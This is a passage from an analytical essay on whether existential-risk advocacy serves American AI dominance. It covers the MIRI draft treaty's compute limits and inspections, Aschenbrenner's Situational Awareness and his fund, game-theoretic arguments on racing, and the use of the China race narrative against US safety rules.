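The statement is so short that people can sign it for incompatible reasons. It doesn't specify who would check compliance, or what would happen to a country that refused. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone like Bannon could back it in the hope of stopping Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. It also doesn't specify whose public would have to agree. In a poll the institute published alongside it, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the pollsters had asked only Americans. The signatures show that people of very different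 politics, including some who spent their careers on American military strength, are prepared to support a limit on American companies, but they give little indication of the terms those people would accept.

Team Human's 2026 petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". A group of popular video makers promotes it, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

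### The draft treaty

Four MIRI researchers wrote the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty in fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

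The treaty's central limit is on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would not. Developers could keep using models trained before the treaty, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so neither company could legally train such a model again.

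To enforce a limit on computation, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it had declared to the other members. Inspectors would check, in person and with cameras and power readings, whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. The threshold of 16 is based on how long training would take. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the 16-chip limit could therefore train a small model without permission, but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

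That margin would not last if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need about 1.2 × 10²², and the same hidden cluster could train it in nine days. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of the plan, which is the most intrusive.

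China would have the same formal powers as the United States. The two countries would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs the treaty, and the Council could act only when both agreed. Each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site for any training run between the two thresholds and approve it in writing, so a Chinese official could stop a medium-sized training run in California. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, which would undo much of what Washington has done since October 2022 to restrict chip sales to China. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent, so Washington could still refuse China the equipment to make its own chips.

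A member that suspected cheating could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely partly on spying to fill this gap. Both governments would run their own intelligence efforts, receive everything the technical staff learned, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

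Members would normally begin with sanctions against a country that kept building. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by force. They could not use these measures as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a government. Any country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters to do so.

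### A cap on data centres

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the blog of the American investor Albert Wenger, proposes a simpler measure, in which the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that AI systems which improve their own successors will need vastly more computing capacity, so even a crude cap on construction would delay them considerably.

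The attraction is that large data centres are hard to hide, because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. Under the post's plan, which borrows its verification method from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries would declare their large sites, account for their chips as they now account for uranium and plutonium, and admit inspectors. Countries further behind could join and build more. The post also argues that the companies would gain, because they are spending faster than their customers can absorb their existing products, yet none of them can slow down alone without losing ground. It concedes that share prices would probably fall.

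The post gives no figures, and which country the cap would favour depends on them. Suppose one country had 30 gigawatts and the other 10, and each could add five. The ratio would fall from 3 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1, which helps the country that is behind. But newer chips do more calculation per gigawatt. As long as export controls keep the best chips from China, an equal allowance in gigawatts would give American companies more computing power. The cap would also not limit better training methods, which Scher and colleagues consider serious enough to ban.

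### What the proposals would cost the United States

All of these proposals would bind American developers, and several would bind them hardest. The 2023 letter would have stopped only companies at the frontier, which in practice were American. The draft treaty would set the same numerical limits for both countries and let each check the other's compliance. The Statement on Superintelligence applies to everyone but has no mechanism for putting it into effect.

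The costs of a halt would fall mainly on the companies that are ahead, their investors and Nvidia, which would lose much of the demand for new training chips. Some advocates would lose money too. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, and a long halt would hurt that investment. 第一财经's *超千名AI从业者联名请求* (2026), a Chinese business news story, reports that 1,134 people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading AI companies signed a public call in July 2026 for a way to slow AI down. Many of them presumably hold shares whose value depends on AI advancing quickly.

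The MIRI researchers also accept limits on the United States that an advocate of American primacy could hardly support. Their plan would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and give Beijing a veto over American training runs. They list as one of its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they still recommend it because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

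These proposals are the strongest evidence against the claim that existential-risk advocacy as a whole is a strategy for American dominance. The people behind them are too central to the movement to count as exceptions. Yudkowsky helped to found the field, and the Future of Life Institute organised its two best-known petitions. If the advocacy were such a strategy, its leading figures would be unlikely to spend years asking American companies to stop. The proposals don't rule out narrower claims about other advocates, who may well want an American lead. The former officials who defended the chip controls said openly that they wanted one.

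### Would a freeze keep the leader ahead?

If every country stopped tomorrow, the best models would still be American. The Future of Life Institute came close to making this a selling point when it said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months "is not long enough" for other countries to catch up. The answer was meant to reassure American readers, but a Chinese critic could quote it as proof that the pause was safe for the United States because it was short.

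How much a halt favours the leader depends on where it sets the limit for training and how long it lasts. In 2023 the limit was GPT-4, and companies with weaker models could keep improving them up to that level. Had the pause lasted three years instead of six months, Chinese developers would probably have drawn level. The draft treaty is stricter and would be worse for them, because its limit is below what the leading companies have already reached. American companies could keep selling their existing models, while a Chinese company a few months behind could not legally train an equal. The critics are right on this narrow point, since applying the same rules to everyone would preserve the American lead.

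The treaty would not necessarily give the United States dominance. The dominance doctrine is about a future superintelligence, which nobody could build under the treaty, so a head start would be worth much less. A lead of a few months in present models would still bring the United States money and some military benefit, but in return China would get a veto and much freer access to American chips than it has now.

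Beijing would also have to compare the freeze with what would happen without one. The Chinese lag shrank from years in 2023 to months in 2026. Chinese officials who expect to close the rest of the gap have a reason to refuse, unless they also fear losing control of the technology. If they instead expect automated research to give American companies a lead China can't close, they should want the freeze quickly. Negotiators could make the terms fairer, for example by letting companies that are behind train up to the level of the best existing models before the ceiling applies. That would allow some dangerous progress in exchange for a treaty China might sign. The trade seems reasonable if the existing models are as manageable as MIRI assumes in its plan, which lets people keep using them.

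### Who would enforce it?

A worldwide ban needs someone to enforce it, and the obvious candidate is the country with the strongest armed forces. Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for the use of force: a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel; the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the United States took part in an attack on a much weaker country. They also cite the Western embargo on communist states during the Cold War as a precedent for denying chips to countries outside the treaty. The supply chain gives the United States a further advantage. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML builds the machines that print them.

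On paper, China would have identical rights. If an American company broke the ban, China could lawfully attack the data centre, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate. It is hard to believe that either government would keep such a promise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it unlikely that one nuclear power would go to war over another's seemingly harmless computing, though they allow that it might if a decisive advantage were plainly close. Between the United States and China, the treaty would therefore depend mostly on mutual inspection and on each side's fear that the other would start building again.

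Countries other than the United States and China would face most of the threat of force. Brazil or South Korea could join the treaty but would have no vote in the Council, which could amend the text without them. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against their own strikes. Critics have good reason to call this domination, but the two countries would share it. Someone seeking American dominance would be unlikely to propose sharing control of the most important technology with China.

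A more serious problem is that Washington could adopt only the convenient half of the plan. Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take before any treaty exists, including keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries, making export controls flexible enough to keep up with the technology, and keeping chips and know-how away from "groups of concern". A government that took only these steps would have a policy much like the existing chip controls, with a better argument for it. Scher and colleagues clearly intend more, since they also call for hotlines to Beijing, joint work with China on standards for testing open-weight models, and no secret data centres. But they can't control which items a government picks, so the effects version of the dominance claim has real support here, even though they want the opposite.

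### Is it cheap to support a treaty that nobody expects?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so endorsing it may carry no risk. Signing a letter also carries little risk. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Musk's case shows that a signature alone is poor evidence of what someone will do. This doubt applies less to people who have built their careers around demanding a halt. The demand hurts advocates politically in Washington, where opponents accuse them of wanting China to win, and an organisation that openly says a halt would mean losing the American lead makes that accusation easier. Yudkowsky and MIRI also have no frontier model to protect.

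They have also tried to make the treaty more likely. MIRI has collected statements by Chinese leaders and scientists to persuade American readers that Beijing might negotiate, whereas someone counting on a Chinese refusal would want Americans to believe that it never will. The memo quotes Xi Jinping, who in July 2026 called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to prevent loss of control. When world leaders spoke at the United Nations that September about reining in the race, Aguirre (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement* that their calls were welcome but that the situation required practical solutions.

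MIRI chose its quotations to make a case, and a speech in favour of global rules commits a government to much less than admitting American inspectors would. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* that Beijing dismissed American company leaders' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as fear-mongering. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, are unsure whether inspectors could verify a moratorium or whether states would tolerate the monitoring it required. They expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

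If China does refuse, advocates will have to decide whether to ask the United States to stop alone. The 2023 letter came closer to that, since it asked the leading laboratories to pause at once. Scher and colleagues are less favorable to the idea. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and they insist that a halt has to cover every country to work. That is a sensible view for anyone who fears superintelligence from any source. But it means they would give up the American lead only under an agreement that Beijing has not been asked to sign, whereas the pause the institute demanded in 2023 did not depend on one.

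## "Situational Awareness" and the proposal for an American superintelligence project

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, and that an American lead is also the only realistic way to build it safely (Aschenbrenner 2024). Aschenbrenner therefore wants to keep the American lead for the sake of safety as well as power, unlike the former officials who defended the chip controls as a means to American power, and unlike the campaigners for a worldwide halt, who offered to give up the lead to make AI safer.

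Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company regarded this as a leak (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*).

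In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner places himself between two camps. He credits the "doomers", who want an indefinite pause, with foresight but says they ignore the threat from authoritarian states. He thinks the enthusiasts who oppose any restraint are denying how powerful the technology will be. He calls his own view "AGI realism" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). It holds that superintelligence will be a weapon, that "America must lead", and that the dangers are real but manageable. He thus explicitly states the lead-for-safety version of the dominance claim, so it doesn't have to be inferred from his conduct.

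### The argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner begins by estimating that the computing power behind the leading models grows about threefold a year and that better methods contribute about another threefold gain, so "effective compute" rises roughly tenfold a year. That rate would produce a 10,000-fold gain in four years, but he estimates a gain of about 100,000-fold for the four years after GPT-4. He thinks a gain of that size separates GPT-2, which he compares to a preschool child, from GPT-4, which he compares to a bright high-school student. Another such jump would make it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then use hundreds of millions of these systems for AI research and make a decade of progress in a year. He expected superintelligence by 2030. AI has advanced fast enough since 2024 that this timetable no longer looks eccentric.

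In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks it would probably let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. In a very fast takeoff, a lead of a few months might be enough.

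Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose its lead. He argues that China could make adequate chips with an older manufacturing process, build power stations faster than America can, and steal the methods it lacks. He calls the American controls on chip exports "incredibly prescient" but thinks they are of little use while Chinese spies can steal the results of American research.

His answer, in *IV. The Project*, is a government-led effort he calls the Project. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge, Congress will spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. The companies might remain private, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do when they work for the Pentagon. He argues that the government should be in charge because no start-up can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, no chief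 executive should command a weapon like superintelligence, and competing companies can't easily agree to slow down.

Aschenbrenner finally argues that a large American lead would help with safety. He expects that keeping control of superhuman systems may require a delay of, say, six months in the middle of the fastest progress, or the use of much of the available compute for safety research. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to do this. In his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal in which Washington promised not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, while China gave up its own superintelligence project and accepted safety rules.

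Aschenbrenner says his main claim about the Project is a prediction rather than a recommendation. That is hard to take at face value, because he also calls the Project the "only sane" option and says that starting earlier would be better. Critics in the effective altruism movement objected that such a prediction helps to fulfill itself, since officials who read that a race is inevitable have a reason to enter it.

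### Would anyone spend the lead?

By Aschenbrenner's standard, a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all" for safety. The actual lead in 2026 is about three to eight months, so his six-month delay would use up most or all of it. A merged project might do better than today's companies, since it could pool their chips and stop publishing its methods. But the lead would have to grow several times over to reach two years.

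The main difficulty would remain even with a longer lead, because the assumption that makes the lead valuable also makes it risky to give up. If a few months could decide a war, a president who gave up six months for safety would be taking a large military risk on the advice of researchers who might be wrong. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem. He imagines officials with ambiguous safety measurements wondering whether to postpone the next training run by three months, just as a report arrives that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He does not say what they should do, and admits he is "not confident" that a government project would handle it competently. He also doesn't specify which warning signs would require a delay, or who could order one over the military's objections.

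*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. It argues that the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. But a sudden jump is also the hardest case for safety, since control methods that worked on one system might fail on a far stronger one a few months later. And a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The argument doesn't depend on any estimate of how likely loss of control is. It shows only that someone who finds the military case convincing should worry more about control than someone who doesn't.

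They also doubt that winning would protect democracy, which Aschenbrenner most wants to save. The few people in charge of such a system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China. Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is worse, because a private chief executive would hold that power without a constitution, courts or a Senate to limit it. He suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials. He is probably right that elected government is better, but his argument is about who should build superintelligence and offers little reason to build it quickly.

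### How China would respond

Aschenbrenner expects China to race, spy and perhaps attack. He writes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" and wants the government to defend its data centres against sabotage. But he also assumes that China would hold back until it had clearly lost and then accept the deal, which is a weak assumption. Beijing would have the most reason to strike, and the least reason to trust an American promise, just as an American victory became certain. By Aschenbrenner's account, the United States could by then disarm China, so nothing would force Washington to keep its promise.

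Katzke and Futerman set out three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The country might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous amounts of power, chips and staff. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning and prefer to keep racing. That third case requires a close race, so the condition that would keep China from attacking would also leave America without a two-year lead in which to slow down and work on safety. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the plan.

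Some people who want the United States to stay strong in AI reached a similar conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major AI powers.

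The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser than the name implies. A nuclear power can see a missile launch and knows what it means, but a state watching a foreign data centre has to guess whether the chips are serving customers or training something decisive. Sabotage fails if the state acts too late, and acting too early may start a war over an ordinary product. Rendall and colleagues cite a critique by David Abecassis of MIRI, who helped write the draft treaty, on the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. They also warn that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

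*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that the United States keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, so it is not a plan for equality with China. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject sole American possession of superintelligence, the goal that defines the strongest form of the dominance claim, on grounds of American security. Their position is hard to dismiss as coming from outside existential-risk advocacy, because Hendrycks's organisation gathered the signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction.

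### Can the secrets be kept?

Aschenbrenner thinks poor security alone would justify a government project. If China stole the finished model, it could use the results of American spending to start its own rapid cycle of AI research, and American caution would not slow it down. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated the leading laboratories already. If the project began by merging those laboratories, any spies in them would become part of it.

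Aschenbrenner proposes that the government vet staff, watch them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave. Katzke and Futerman reply that such conditions would drive away talented people and that concentrating the work in a few places would make it easier to destroy in one attack. They also note that the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy. Aschenbrenner himself says that someone could pass on the essential recipe for training a model "in a one-hour call". That makes secrecy look even harder to maintain, because guards and locked rooms protect a finished model's files much better than they protect what people know.

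Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the plan that even perfect secrecy would not resolve. If China can steal the work, it keeps pace and the lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to use force. Security is still useful outside a race. A government that wanted a treaty would also want to keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, and it could tighten security at the laboratories without promising to reach superintelligence first.

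### The case for mutual restraint

Aschenbrenner's main reason for racing anyway is that he considers a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating changed nothing. An agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would be much less stable, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. This is a strong objection to a treaty that lets both sides stay close to superintelligence. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would ban training well below the level that leading companies have already reached, because a country that cheated would have further to go and there would be more time to catch it.

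*National Security Is Not International Security*, a critique from within the effective altruism movement, presents Aschenbrenner's position as shared by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants an alliance of democracies to lead. The distinction in its title matters because, as Current Affairs argued, a rival responds to one country's defensive measures with its own. Katzke and Futerman try to show that cooperation is also in each country's selfish interest.

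They model the choice as a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* can expect 10*p* points from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even a rather suspicious government should hold back.

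The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it so low because they think the winner would still face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy. A president who trusted American engineers might set it at 12, which would make racing the better choice whatever China did. The game would then be the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner sees the world. He disagrees with Katzke and Futerman more about how bad winning would be than about strategy.

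In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard both outcomes as equally disastrous, they will build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could achieve this, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. I find this the least convincing part of the paper. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public, and they use the same kind of data centre for both civilian AI and superintelligence work, which is why the MIRI researchers want inspectors to check what the chips are doing.

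### What Washington did with the idea

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman).

Aschenbrenner plausibly influenced the recommendation, which came five months after his essay and used the comparison he had made famous, to the Manhattan Project. But *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before his essay brought it to wider attention, so the commission could have taken the idea from them. The Manhattan Project is also the first comparison that many Americans would think of for a secret, expensive race to build a weapon.

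The commission called for the race but left out Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead, which was to have time to slow down. A government could adopt only the half of his plan that suits it, as it could with the MIRI treaty. His plan is more vulnerable to this than the treaty because the part that appeals to Washington comes first, while the sacrifice of slowing down comes later, at the discretion of whoever is in charge.

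The government has so far not built the Project. Katzke and Futerman judged in late 2024 that the dominant aim in Washington was still a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Two years later the leading laboratories were still separate, competing private companies, and the Trump administration had allowed some of the chip sales to China that the controls Aschenbrenner admired were meant to stop. The race with China became a common argument in company lobbying, but that didn't require a government project. So although the essay gave officials a vivid case for seeking primacy, it is weaker evidence for the effects version of the dominance claim than its fame suggests.

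### The fund

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, alongside the essay. The fund began with about $225 million from backers including the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). It bought shares in companies that supply the AI boom, such as the data-centre operator CoreWeave, the memory maker SK Hynix and the power supplier Bloom Energy, and its assets grew to more than $20 billion.

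Much of that was borrowed money. Stanciuc reports leverage of roughly four to one. At that ratio, a fund holds four dollars of shares for each dollar of its investors' money, so a 17% fall in prices costs them about two-thirds of it. AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, and the banks demanded more collateral. Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that the fund lost 67% that month and sold most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel. Fortune (2026) reported that the sale price was more than 10% below market value. American regulators later asked banks for information about the fund's trading, which doesn't in itself imply wrongdoing.

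The fund survived, and because of its large earlier gains it was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported in November that the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. Aschenbrenner was discussing a return to borrowing. In a letter dated 24 November, he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028.

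His fund would have suffered from the indefinite pause that he calls naive, and it stood to gain from the rush to build data centres that he recommends, which is a good reason to check his arguments against a pause with particular care. These interests have less bearing on American dominance, because SK Hynix is South Korean, and a supplier of memory or electricity profits from rapid construction whether or not the United States wins. A government takeover of the laboratories could even reduce the value of his Anthropic shares.

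He was also open about the interest, mentioning in the essay that he had made a large, leveraged bet on Nvidia in early 2023. Betting his own money on rapid progress more than a year before he published is fairly good evidence that he believed that part of the forecast. It doesn't show whether he would accept a six-month delay for safety, which would cost the fund money just as its predictions were coming true.

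## The use of China as an argument against American safety rules

Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly to allow time for safety work. In Washington, people more often cite China as a reason not to have safety rules. They rely on the race narrative, which presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Many of those who use this narrative most openly oppose existential-risk advocacy, which counts against the claim that the advocacy is a strategy for American dominance.

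### Who has used the race narrative

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim traced this argument in a study called *When the Chips are Down*, which Liu summarised in Transformer. Their account begins in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and continues into Donald Trump's second term. They use congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, industry papers and company submissions to the government, and compare what people said about China with the policies those people wanted. The policies were very different:

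| Who appealed to the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 2018 | No restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| Eric Schmidt's commission, 2021 | Five times more Pentagon spending on AI; tighter controls on chipmaking machines |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A larger military budget for AI |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of a safety-testing bill in California |
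| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre construction; looser copyright rules for training data |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta, 2025 | No patchwork of state AI laws |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell its chips abroad |

Some of these demands contradict each other. Amodei and Nvidia both say they want America to win, but they disagree about whether China should have American chips. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

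The study also covers people close to the safety movement. It discusses the officials from CSET who worked on the chip controls, Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and RAND, Amodei's warning that China could overtake America economically and militarily, and Aschenbrenner's essay. Hashim edits Transformer, which Open Philanthropy funds, so the authors had some reason to treat this group leniently, but they did not. Liu also concedes that some people who tell the race story believe it.

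Safety-minded people who used the race narrative mostly wanted to restrict China, which fits the lead-for-safety version of the dominance claim quite well. Companies that used it mostly wanted money or fewer restrictions on themselves, and their use of it shows that the narrative doesn't depend on existential-risk advocacy. Zuckerberg used it against regulation in 2018, four years before the chip controls. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms".

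A history of this kind can show who made the argument and what they hoped to get, but not how often it changed a decision. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, gives some evidence that the argument spread. Industry witnesses linked fast, lightly regulated AI development to American values and to rivalry with China, and several senators then made the same connection. The senators may already have held this view, since hostility to China was common in both parties.

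Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in separate work that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start if the story becomes widely believed.

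### Andreessen's essay and the California bill

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. If that is right, any rule that slows American developers increases the greatest risk to reduce a smaller one, and the rule's specific requirements matter little.

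The argument works only if losing control of AI is much less likely than a Chinese victory, or much less bad. Andreessen thinks it is, and in the same essay he dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI to kill Americans and Chinese people alike could agree with everything he says about China and still want American safety rules.

According to Responsible Statecraft, Andreessen said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China, and start to say that "we need to beat the Chinese". He was describing his own success, so he may have exaggerated it. But Hashim told the same magazine that very experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works", and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans would not support meaningful AI regulation because they wanted to preserve American technological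 dominance.

In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which was the first American proposal of its kind. Transformer reports that the firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

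California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He mainly objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. It is therefore hard to know how much the warnings about China contributed to the veto.

OpenAI also opposed the bill. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute points out that fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

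In this dispute, an organisation at the centre of existential-risk advocacy wanted to restrict the leading American companies, and a firm that openly wanted America to beat China spent money to stop it. This is hard to explain if the advocates' real purpose was American dominance. A critic could answer that the bill would have helped the largest companies by burdening smaller ones, as Erwin says of licensing, but helping them in this way wouldn't put the United States further ahead of China.

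In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The ban did not become law. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". OpenAI had once called regulation essential, but its president was now funding a campaign against much of it.

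### The executive order of May 2026

The race narrative also reached the president directly. In spring 2026 the White House drafted an executive order in response to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a mild draft that mostly directed the government to improve its own computer defences.

The disputed part of the draft was a voluntary review of new models. A developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model" under a classified standard that the National Security Agency would lead in setting. If it was, the developer could give the government and selected partners access up to 90 days before release so that they could find and fix weak points in important software. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI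 had indicated that they supported the review, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

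David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him that morning. Sacks reportedly feared that companies would in practice come to need approval before releasing a model, and that a later administration would make the review compulsory. Kahn reports that Sacks had said earlier in the week he wouldn't oppose the order. Semafor reported that Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk persuaded the White House to drop it, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Musk denied this in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, saying that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign.

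There are other explanations for the delay. An Axios report, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), quoted a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. These accounts come from anonymous people who have their own positions to defend, and more than one could be true. Trump may not have needed much persuading about China if he already disliked regulation, but China was the reason he gave publicly. He gave a similar reason in September when he rejected company leaders' call to slow down, as Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

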